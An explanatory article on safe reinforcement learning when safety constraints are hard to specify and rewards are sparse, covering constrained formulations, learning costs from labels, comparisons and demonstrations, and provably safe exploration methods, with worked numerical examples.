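# Learning safe policies when safety constraints are hard to specify and rewards are sparse: the main approaches and the data they need

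## What is the problem, and why do unclear constraints and rare rewards make each other worse?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for a robot, the positions of its joints and nearby objects), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as a single attempt to pick up a cup, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce.

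*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many learning algorithms as a loop of two steps. They estimate from experience how good the current policy is, then change the policy to improve on that estimate. An agent that only repeated its best known action would never find a better one, so the algorithm also makes it try actions whose results are uncertain. This exploration is dangerous because the agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it. A harmful action in a video game only forces a restart, but a robot arm working next to a person may injure them.

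The danger is harder to manage because often nobody can state exactly which states and actions are unsafe. The reward is also often sparse, meaning the agent receives it only on rare events, typically when the whole task succeeds. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022), a method that learns reusable skills from earlier data, treats the two conditions as one problem because many practical tasks have both.

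### Kinds of safety requirement

The usual way to bring safety into the mathematics is to keep it separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds two things to the ordinary learning problem: a cost function, which charges a number for unsafe states or actions, and a budget d, the total cost that the policy may incur. If R(π) stands for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost over an episode, the problem reads:

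maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this kind of constrained problem as the standard formalism for safe exploration. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the expected-cost form as one of the most popular of the seven formulations it reviews.

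C(π) is an average, so a policy can meet the budget even if some episodes go far over it. Suppose each unsafe time step adds 1 to the cost and the budget is 1. A policy with one unsafe step in every episode meets the budget, and so does a policy with 100 unsafe steps in one of every 100 episodes and none in the rest. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes more generally that even the best policy under an expected-cost constraint can break the safety condition on individual trajectories. Researchers have therefore formulated stricter requirements.

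| Requirement | Condition | What a policy may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost within a budget | average total cost ≤ d | go far over budget in some episodes |
| Bounded failure probability | chance of any unsafe state in an episode ≤ δ | fail in a share δ of episodes, however badly |
| Bound in every state | cost ≤ a fixed limit at every step, with certainty | incur small costs that add up over time |
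| No violation | chance of any cost above zero = 0 | nothing unsafe |

The chance of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode also keeps the failure probability at or below 5%. But a policy with a low failure probability can still exceed that budget. If it fails in 1% of episodes and then stays unsafe for 100 steps, it averages 1 unsafe step per episode, twenty times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing algorithm because many robotics specifications, such as a limit on the chance of a collision, are naturally statements about probability.

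Setting the budget to zero turns a CMDP into the strictest requirement in the table, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if they practically never occur. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that this is the right target wherever a violation would be catastrophic. They consider positive budgets suitable for things like battery use or wear, yet most earlier work uses them for everything. A typical budget in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks, is 25. However, Wachi and colleagues observe that policies under the almost-sure conditions usually earn less reward.

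A safety requirement may cover only the final policy or training as well. A policy that never falls once trained may have fallen thousands of times while learning. Wachi and colleagues record, for each algorithm in their survey, whether its theory guarantees safety during training or only for the final policy. Only one of the online algorithms for the expected-cost form guarantees safety during training, while all but one of those that require a fixed limit to hold with certainty at every step do so. Wagner and colleagues aim only for a safe final policy and assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the forerunner of Safety Gymnasium, had the harder aim of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge in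 *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Why the constraint is hard to write down

Every condition in the table assumes that someone has supplied the cost function or the set of unsafe states. Sometimes this is easy, as with a speed limit, which is a formula that a computer can check at every step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such constraints explicit and contrasts them with implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and the check has to be learned.

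Slack and colleagues illustrate implicit constraints with a household robot that scrubs dishes, cuts apples and sets a cast-iron pot to boil. The robot can safely drop the sponge but not the pot. A rule against dropping anything would forbid harmless behaviour, while a rule against dropping heavy things would leave out the knife. Adding sharp things to the rule would still let the robot tip boiling water over the edge of the stove while holding the pot firmly. Each revision covers only the cases somebody thought of, and the designer would have to repeat the process for every new task.

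It is much easier to tell whether the task succeeded, because the apple is either in two halves or it isn't. People can recognise a good or bad outcome far more easily than they can describe the behaviour that leads to it, which is one reason hard-to-write constraints and sparse rewards so often occur together. A designer could give the agent more frequent rewards for intermediate steps, but those steps need describing too, and the descriptions go wrong in similar ways. Of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used rewards or penalties for intermediate behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One included a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

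A constraint can be hard to define even when failure is easy to recognise. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) studies robots for which the conditions leading to a catastrophe are difficult to specify in advance, but the catastrophe itself is obvious, such as the robot falling over or dropping an object on the floor. The paper can therefore assume an indicator that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. This indicator is much weaker than a constraint. If a pot slips at step 40 because the robot gripped it poorly at step 10, the indicator stays at 0 until step 40, when it is too late to prevent the failure. A useful constraint would have ruled out the poor grip. Deriving such a constraint from the indicator requires connecting failures with the actions that preceded them, which takes examples of failures.

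Even the indicator is not always available. Slack and colleagues assume that a robot facing a new task receives a sparse success signal but no violation signal, so it must learn about safety entirely from older data.

### How the two difficulties interact

In an invented task, an agent acting at random succeeds in 1 episode out of 1,000, has a violation in 1 out of 20, and never does both in the same episode. If p is the chance of success and q the chance of a violation, the agent needs an average of 1/p = 1,000 episodes to reach its first reward and has an average of q/p = 50 violations on the way. Until then, it has no evidence that the task can be done. Its chance of reaching the first reward without a violation is p/(p+q), or about 2%. There is also a 37% chance that the first 1,000 episodes contain no success, and one success is seldom enough to learn from.

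The obvious response is to explore more carefully. Whether this helps depends on what the caution does to the ratio q/p.

| Exploration | Success | Violation | Expected episodes to first reward | Expected violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Avoids mainly the dangerous actions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Timid in everything | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
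| Never approaches the object | never | never | no limit | 0 |

The timid agent commits a tenth as many violations per episode but twice as many in total, because it needs twenty times as many episodes to succeed. Caution reduces total violations only if it lowers the violation rate by a larger factor than the success rate. For that, the agent must know which actions are dangerous, which is the constraint that nobody could write down. Without it, the agent can only be cautious about every action, and in manipulation or walking, the movements that lead to success (closing the hand on the pot, shifting weight onto one leg) are often the ones that lead to accidents.

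Rare rewards also lead to more violations, because each additional episode of searching is another chance to run into a hazard that the designer did not foresee. If random exploration succeeded in 1 episode out of 10, the expected number of violations before the first reward would be one half, and an imperfect idea of the constraint might be tolerable.

Caution also slows down learning about safety. An agent that has to infer the constraint from failures will have 50 failures to learn from after 1,000 random episodes, but only 5 after 1,000 well-aimed cautious ones. Wagner and colleagues found a version of this problem in simulation. No method they tested reached near-perfect safety on the harder tasks, which they attributed partly to sparse cost signals.

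### Why a penalty in the reward does not settle the matter

The simplest remedy is to replace the separate constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever a violation occurs. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes this as a common approach, and it requires no special algorithm. In two simulated tasks in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), one with a ball and one with a spaceship, penalties on the scale of the original reward improved learning and reduced the total number of violations. The penalties did not eliminate violations, but a layer that corrected unsafe actions before the agent took them did.

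A penalty applies only after a violation, so it cannot prevent the violations the agent learns from. The designer also has to guess how large the penalty should be. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes this dilemma for a robot reaching around obstacles, where a low collision penalty can lead to reckless movement and a high one can discourage exploration.

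In the invented task, suppose that success adds 1 to the return and each violation subtracts β. Random exploration then has an expected return of 0.001 − 0.05β, while standing still has a return of 0, so exploring is better only if β is below 0.02. Once the agent is skilled, suppose it can choose between a fast policy, which succeeds in 95% of episodes and has a violation in the other 5%, and a careful policy, which succeeds in 86% and never has a violation. The careful policy has the higher return only if β is above 1.8. A penalty large enough to make the finished policy careful is therefore at least 90 times too large for exploration to be worthwhile at the start. The problem is worse before the first success, because the agent has seen only zeros and penalties, and on that evidence standing still is the best policy for any β above zero.

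The Atari game Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions bring small negative ones. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that standard algorithms learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. They expected similar trouble outside games. For example, a robot that loses reward when it damages itself may learn not to search a disaster area for survivors, because early exploration is much more likely to end in damage than in a rescue.

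Better exploration has since solved the game. Go-Explore averaged almost 60,000 points on Pitfall when its designers gave it some knowledge of the game, and *Never Give Up* (2020) introduced an agent that scored above zero without such help. But these methods succeed by seeking out unfamiliar states. When the game gives no reward, the *Never Give Up* agent tries to pass through every state it can control. This is harmless in a game where the agent can start again after dying, but a physical robot that explored this way would run into the hazards around it.

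Designers can also penalize crashes too lightly. Knox and colleagues found that seven of nine published reward functions for driving gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American is estimated to drive. The sample is small and one of its tasks was a racing game, but such results are unsurprising given the usual design process. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues concede that a realistic collision penalty might leave a learning car stuck in place, and they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. This schedule penalizes crashes only lightly early in training, so it is better suited to a simulator than to real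 roads.

In a CMDP, the designer does not have to guess the right size for the penalty. The designer sets a budget, and the algorithm can adjust the penalty to meet it, for instance through a Lagrange multiplier. However, the agent may still learn to do nothing. Where standing still is safe, it satisfies every budget, and until the agent finds a reward, no other policy has earned more.

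## Where does the safety signal come from when nobody can write the constraint down?

A budget can't be applied without a cost function. When nobody can write one down, the algorithm has to learn it from people's judgements or behaviour. The methods differ in how much work they require from those people and how much must be inferred.

### Labels on single states and actions

The simplest signal is a failure indicator, which marks only the accident itself. A sensor can often supply it, and some safety critics learn from nothing else. A person who labels every state-action pair can also mark what led to the accident, such as the poor grip that made a pot slip. The algorithm then only has to train a classifier to tell safe pairs from unsafe ones.

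The labeller's job is much harder when every state needs a label. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced a method called RLSF and tested it on 14 simulated tasks, seven of which needed a label for every state. In one of those seven, where a robot has to reach a target without touching obstacles, RLSF used labels on about 7,900 1,000-step trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in an episode), or about 7.9 million labels. A script that knew the true cost did the labelling in the experiments, but a person labelling one state per second for eight hours a day would need about 274 days.

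### One label for a whole trajectory

RLSF can also use coarser labels. The evaluator labels a segment of a trajectory, or the whole trajectory, unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The algorithm copies this label to every state in the segment and trains a classifier on the copied labels. These labels are always correct for unsafe states but wrong for safe states that share a segment with an unsafe one.

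If a state appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the classifier's ideal estimate that the state is safe is g/(g+b). RLSF assigns the state a cost of 1 if this estimate is below 0.5. A harmless patch of floor that appears 20 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones scores 0.4, so the agent learns to avoid it needlessly. Such errors only make the agent too cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost, provided that every state has appeared in the labelled data and the labels are correct.

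In the seven tasks where one label per trajectory was enough, RLSF used between about 650 and 4,200 labels. In seven of the 11 benchmark tasks outside driving, it came within roughly 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. Whole-trajectory labels would not have worked in the driving tasks, because an untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier no safe examples. A cost function learned with one simulated robot could be reused, without new labels, to train a robot with a different body about as well as with the true cost.

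RLSF still needs the designer to set the budget, and it assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe. Both fit poorly with judgements that depend on context. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Most people couldn't say how many seconds outside the lane are too many, but they could watch the drive and accept or reject it.

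### How TraCeS turns a verdict into costs

TraCeS is given neither the cost function nor the budget. The labeller's tolerance is contained in the verdict itself. A neural network reads the trajectory one step at a time and gives each step a factor f between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the trajectory is still acceptable:

P(acceptable) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T

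Training adjusts the network until these products match the labels. If a trajectory has three steps with factors 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95, the product is 0.56, and step 2 accounts for most of the drop from 1. A step that is common in accepted trajectories tends to get a factor near 1 even when it occurs in a rejected one, because it does little to distinguish accepted trajectories from rejected ones.

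Algorithms for constrained problems need costs that add up across steps, so TraCeS sets each step's cost to the negative logarithm of its factor. The three steps have costs of 0.01, 0.51 and 0.05, for a total of 0.57. The designer chooses only the share of trajectories that should be acceptable, which was 90% in the main experiments. That share sets a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on the average cost per trajectory. If all of a policy's trajectories had the same cost as this one, the average would be more than five times the limit.

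Using logarithms makes the constraint slightly stricter than the designer asked for. If half of a policy's trajectories have a predicted probability of 1 and the other half 0.8, the average is exactly 90%. Their costs are 0 and 0.223, and the average cost of 0.112 exceeds the budget. Low and colleagues show that the error is always toward strictness, but their result concerns the predicted probabilities, which can be wrong.

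Because no factor can exceed 1, the predicted probability can never rise as the trajectory continues. The method therefore assumes that a violation cannot be undone. That assumption suits collisions and any limit on accumulated cost, but not a limit on average speed over a whole journey, which a driver can exceed halfway and still meet by the end.

In each round of TraCeS, the agent collects trajectories, the labeller judges those with the most uncertain cost estimates from the network, the network retrains, and a standard constrained algorithm improves the policy using the new costs. Low and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25 unsafe steps. The table shows average return, then average cost, for the eight tasks on which they also ran RLSF. The Circle tasks require a robot to circle an area without crossing its boundaries, and the other four limit a running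 robot's speed.

| Task | True cost and budget known | RLSF (budget known) | TraCeS (neither known) | Labelled trajectories, RLSF / TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 / 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 3,422 / 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 / 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 7,601 / 4,341 |
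| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 / 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 4,349 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 6,690 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 / 5,735 |

TraCeS stayed within the hidden budget on average in all 12 tasks. The algorithm given the true cost did so in only seven, because its adjustable penalty tends to swing around the limit. TraCeS's reward was 79% to 99% of that algorithm's in 11 tasks and higher in Hopper. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight tasks they shared and used fewer labelled trajectories in six. RLSF often left most of the budget unused, as expected of a method that misclassifies safe states as unsafe.

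The label counts understate the labelling work. Each labelled trajectory had a label every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, marking whether a violation had occurred so far. The 2,749 trajectories for HalfCheetah therefore contained about 137,000 labels. A person would have to make fewer judgements than that, because once a violation has occurred, all later labels in the trajectory are the same. The counts also leave out the labelled recordings used to pretrain the network. When Low and colleagues removed this pretraining in four tasks, the policies got less reward but stayed within budget.

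TraCeS kept the average cost within the budget of 25 in two of four tasks when it learned from 5,000 trajectories, each with a single safety label at the end. It slightly exceeded the budget in a third task and averaged 50.8, about twice the budget, in HalfCheetah. Labelling at regular checkpoints within each trajectory seems to matter more than the number of trajectories. With regular checkpoints and only 1,000 labelled trajectories, average costs stayed below 25 in all 12 tasks, although the return in Walker2d fell by a quarter.

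All of these results describe the policy after training. TraCeS learns from rejected trajectories as well as accepted ones, and Low and colleagues say that early exploration can be unsafe.

### Comparisons between trajectories

People may find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to judge either one alone. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every trajectory a total cost C and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

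P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(A) − C(B)))

Under the preference model, people choose trajectory A over trajectory B 88% of the time if B's cost is 2 higher. But comparisons only rank trajectories, so they cannot show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore combines comparisons with a safe or unsafe label for each trajectory.

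They argue that a learned cost model can rank and label trajectories correctly and still mislead the agent, because an expected-cost constraint depends on how bad the bad trajectories are. Suppose nine trajectories cost 1 each, a tenth costs 60 because one collision led to many more, and the budget is 5. The average cost is 6.9, so the policy is unsafe. A model that gives the tenth trajectory a cost of 10 still ranks all ten correctly and labels the tenth unsafe, but the average falls to 1.9 and the policy appears safe.

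Li and colleagues train the model to place unsafe trajectories at least a margin δ above the safety threshold. They prove that this yields more trajectories with high estimated costs than ordinary training does. This makes underestimates less likely, but the data still don't measure how severe each accident was, and the designer has to choose δ. TraCeS largely avoids the problem by using how often trajectories are acceptable rather than how costly they are on average.

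Some methods also assume that people can judge safety separately from success. *Safe RLHF*, a method for language models, collects separate labels for the two. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers it more realistic to assume that each preference reflects an unknown mixture of aims. For example, a person may prefer the faster of two drives without thinking the slower one was unsafe. A model that treats this choice as a safety judgement would learn that driving slowly is dangerous.

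Each comparison takes little effort, but a guarantee may require a great many. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that learns about both reward and safety entirely from yes-or-no human judgements, including whether a trajectory met each constraint. The paper bounds how much data the agent needs to reach a permitted error ε, with leading terms that grow as 1/ε⁶ for trajectories and 1/ε⁸ for human answers. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bounds by about 64 and 256, respectively. These are upper limits from a proof, so far less data may be enough in practice. In the paper's experiments, the method kept a margin of safety throughout training, while a baseline with an adjustable penalty repeatedly crossed the safety limit but came closer to the best possible reward.

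### Expert demonstrations and what they leave open

The safety signal can also come from expert demonstrations, which need no labels. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses them to infer the constraint. If an expert avoids a state that would have led to more reward, that state is probably forbidden. The algorithm has to know the reward function to tell when the expert gave up reward.

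*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common version with an inner and an outer loop:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, which at the start may forbid nothing.
2. Compare the states this policy visits with those the expert visits.
3. Train a classifier to separate the two groups, and forbid the states that only the learner visits.
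4. Repeat until the learner behaves like the expert.

A small invented grid shows how this works. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 10.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X | Goal |
| D | E | F |

The expert goes from Start through A, B and C to Goal, which takes four moves and earns 6. The route through X takes two moves and would have earned 8, so if the expert is trying to earn as much as possible, X must be forbidden. The route through D, E and F also earns 6, so the expert had no reason to choose one route over the other. D, E and F could each be safe or deadly, which leaves eight different constraints that fit the demonstration equally well.

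Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They assume the expert usually takes better routes but sometimes takes worse ones. If the chance of a route is proportional to e raised to its return, and only these three routes exist, the expert's route has an 11% probability when nothing is forbidden. Forbidding X raises this to 50%, more than forbidding any other square would. Also forbidding D, E or F raises it to 100%, but the demonstration gives no reason to choose one of these over another. It gives little reason to forbid any of them, since the expert may have gone over the top by chance.

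More demonstrations of the same journey would help somewhat. An expert with no preference would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the upper route ten times in a row, so ten such trips would teach the algorithm that something is wrong with the lower route, but not which square. It would be better to ask the expert to travel from D to F. If the expert goes straight through E, all three squares are safe. Existing methods can need many demonstrations, so *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this choice of start and goal.

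The severity of the danger is just as uncertain. X may be strictly forbidden or carry a penalty, and any penalty above 2 would make the detour worthwhile. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) covers graded constraints like this. Trajectory labels are similarly ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's total cost and to the budget leaves a model's predictions unchanged. Low and colleagues built a simple comparison method that learned a cost and a budget directly, and it exceeded the true budget in seven of the 12 tasks. They present the costs in TraCeS as useful substitutes for the hidden ones and do not claim to have recovered them.

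Researchers have responded to this ambiguity by keeping several possible constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over candidate constraints, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines the whole set of constraints consistent with the expert's behavior. A cautious agent could then avoid every square that at least one plausible constraint forbids, but in the grid it would never use the lower route.

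Demonstrations must be safe and must also earn a high reward. If the expert crosses an unsafe square without harm, the algorithm treats that square as allowed. If the expert takes a longer route out of habit, the algorithm forbids a safe square on the shorter one. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) reports some tolerance of imperfect demonstrations, but it considers only affine constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of variables. Many tasks may also have no suitable expert. Chirra and colleagues give the example of robot arms built so differently from human arms that a person cannot demonstrate the movement.

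Sparse rewards weaken the inference further. If moves in the grid carry no penalty and only arrival is rewarded, all three routes earn 10. The expert then loses nothing by avoiding X, so the detour is no longer evidence of danger. A discount factor restores a small difference because the longer route delays the reward, but an expert could easily overlook it. ICRL is most informative when the reward separates good routes from mediocre ones, which a designer with only a success signal does not have.

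ICRL also does not avoid violations during training. In the first round, the learner has no constraint and goes straight through X, and the algorithm uses this visit to detect that the learner and the expert differ. Training should therefore run in a simulator. The learned constraint may be useful elsewhere, because Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) found in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies or rewards.

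### Constraints stated in ordinary language

A person could tell the robot not to spill boiling water, and a new task may need only a new sentence. To follow that instruction, the algorithm has to work out from sensor data which object is the pot, whether the water is hot, and how far the pot can tilt before it spills. Learning to do this requires sentences paired with examples of states or trajectories that obey or break them. Someone still has to label those examples, but the labelling is done in advance and can serve many constraints.

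A constraint written as a sentence can also omit the same things as a formula. For example, a rule against dropping heavy objects would not cover a knife. A vision-language model could instead accept or reject each trajectory. Its decisions could serve as labels for a method such as TraCeS, but any mistakes would become wrong labels in the data.

### Wrong labels and missing dangers

Most published results use labels from a script that is never wrong. Low and colleagues tested how errors affect TraCeS by flipping a share of the labels in four tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories in each. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which holds for three of the tasks, but in the fourth, Hopper, a 5% error rate raised the average cost from 18.0 to 33.9, over the budget of 25. At 20%, three of the four tasks were over budget, and the return in one of those had also fallen by more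 than a third.

They also ran a small experiment in which a person judged whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps, and each method learned from 100 of these labelled trajectories. TraCeS stayed upright in 67% of test runs and RLSF in 50%. Each method had three training runs with ten test runs each, so the comparison is 20 successes against 15, too few to establish a difference. Neither method was close to reliably safe after 100 human labels, even with a constraint as obvious as not falling.

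Dangers that never appear in the data are a more basic problem. If a hazard occurs in 1 of every 2,000 trajectories, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 61% of the time. Selecting unusual trajectories for labelling helps only if the agent has already produced one that contains the hazard. RLSF's guarantee does not cover states missing from its labelled data. Expert demonstrations don't reveal a danger either if the expert had no reason to go near it.

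The learned cost also affects which data the agent collects next. Chirra and colleagues observe that if the learned cost of a region is too high, the policy stays away and never gathers the labels that would correct the mistake. The error can therefore last indefinitely. If the cost is too low, the policy enters the region and the labeller sees what happens, but the agent has to violate the constraint for the error to be discovered.

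## Can an agent learn without a single violation, and how much data would that take?

No algorithm can rule out violations during training unless it starts with some knowledge of where the danger is. Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed hatch it has never opened, in one of two possible worlds. In world A, the hatch leads to the goal, which holds the only reward. In world B, it opens onto a shaft, and the robot falls. Everything else the robot can observe is the same in both worlds.

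A learning algorithm chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far, perhaps with some randomness. The robot's observations are identical in A and B until it opens the hatch, so it is equally likely to open the hatch in both. Any chance of success in A therefore comes with an equal chance of a fall in B, and an algorithm that never falls in B never earns a reward in A. Collecting more data on the near side of the hatch doesn't change this.

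Unlike this robot, a helicopter in flight cannot stay where it is. If every available action might be fatal, even the first step is risky. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call it impossible to keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" for the same reason.

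An agent may also not know which way back is safe. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe an agent that can leave its starting point for a place from which only one of two routes leads home, and each route is equally likely to be the right one. A safe return exists in both cases, but any plan the agent chooses has only a 50% chance of working, so leaving is already a mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a policy safe only if a single return plan would bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability. Most exploration algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake, but a helicopter cannot undo a crash.

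### What can tell the two worlds apart

| Prior knowledge | How it helps at the hatch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | Gives the robot something harmless to do | Whether the hatch is safe |
| Smoothness: similar states and actions have similar results | Measurements nearby limit how dangerous the hatch can be | Anything too far from the measurements |
| A model of the environment | Predicts what happens when the hatch opens | Errors in the model |
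| Records of earlier failures | Show that hatches like this one were fatal | Hatches unlike any in the records |

A robot that only repeats its safe starting policy will never fall, but it won't learn about the hatch. Methods that begin with such a policy, including the barrier-certificate method CRABS, need other knowledge to move beyond it. If an agent learns from records of failures, the violations still happened, either earlier or on another machine. The same can be true when an agent learns entirely from recorded data.

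Smoothness helps because it links the danger in one state to the danger in others. Moldovan and Abbeel consider such links critical. If the danger in each state were independent, the agent could learn nothing about a state's danger before entering it.

### How a safe set grows

Turchetta and colleagues combined a safe start with smoothness in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. In each state it visits, it can take a noisy measurement of a safety value, and the state is safe if the true value is at or above a threshold. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, predicts the value in unvisited states and gives an error range for each prediction. The range is narrow close to earlier measurements and wider further away. The algorithm then works as follows:

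1. Start with a small set of states known to be safe, among which the agent can move freely.
2. Use the measurements to calculate a lower bound on the safety value of each state in the set.
3. Certify a nearby state if its value would stay above the threshold even after falling from that lower bound as fast as the smoothness assumption allows.
4. Set aside any certified state that the agent can't yet reach safely, or from which it couldn't return through certified states.
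5. Find the remaining states where a measurement might certify new ones, and travel to the one with the widest error range.
6. Take a measurement, update the Gaussian process and repeat until the error ranges are narrower than a tolerance ε.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the safety value can change by at most 1 per metre. A rover measures a safety value of 3 at its starting point, with an error of up to 0.5. The true value is at least 2.5, so every point within 2.5 metres is safe. The rover drives 2 metres towards a cliff and measures 1.5, so it can certify 1 more metre as safe. After that metre it measures 0.7 and can certify only another 20 centimetres. Averaging 25 measurements there would cut the error to about 0.1 and let it certify 60 centimetres. The rover therefore needs far more data to make progress near the edge of the safe region than in the middle.

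Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to the tolerance ε. Their bound on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of safely reachable states and to 1/ε². The bound is larger if the safety value changes abruptly from one state to the next.

In one test, the SafeMDP algorithm guided a simulated rover across a digital map of Mars covering 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover had to avoid steep climbs and a crater that it could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that did not check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, while random exploration and a version without the safety threshold both attempted unsafe moves. A version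 that chose measurements without considering whether they could expand the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The proof does not cover this run, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower error ranges than the theorem requires, about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. If a state's lower bound is exactly at the threshold, there is roughly an 8% chance that the true value is below the threshold. The threshold provided some extra protection, since the rover could climb 30° slopes and the algorithm allowed only 25°.

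SafeMDP also needs a measurement that shows how close the agent is to danger. A failure indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 only when the rover falls gives no warning. Turchetta and colleagues use a safety value that jumps in this way as their example of when safe exploration is impossible. Safe-set expansion works well when the designer knows what kind of danger to expect but not where it is. It helps much less when the designer can't say what the danger is, because they may not know what to measure.

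### From safe states to safe policies

A robot arm has a continuous range of positions, and the designer may not know exactly how it will respond to each command. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore certifies whole policies. Its algorithm learns a model of the dynamics, keeps track of every version of the model that fits the data, and calculates a policy's expected cost under the worst of them.

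Suppose the cost budget is 25 and a policy in the safe set has a cost of at most 18 under every plausible model. ActSafe can add any policy similar enough to it that the cost would rise by at most 7. If new data rule out some of the models and the worst-case cost falls to 14, the permitted increase grows to 11. During this expansion phase, the agent ignores the task reward and chooses the safe policy that leads through the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward.

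As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries keeps its expected cost within the budget. They assume at least one safe starting policy, smooth dynamics of limited complexity, random noise with a known distribution, and known reward and cost functions. Their bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more. The bound shows that learning finishes, but it is far too loose for planning an experiment.

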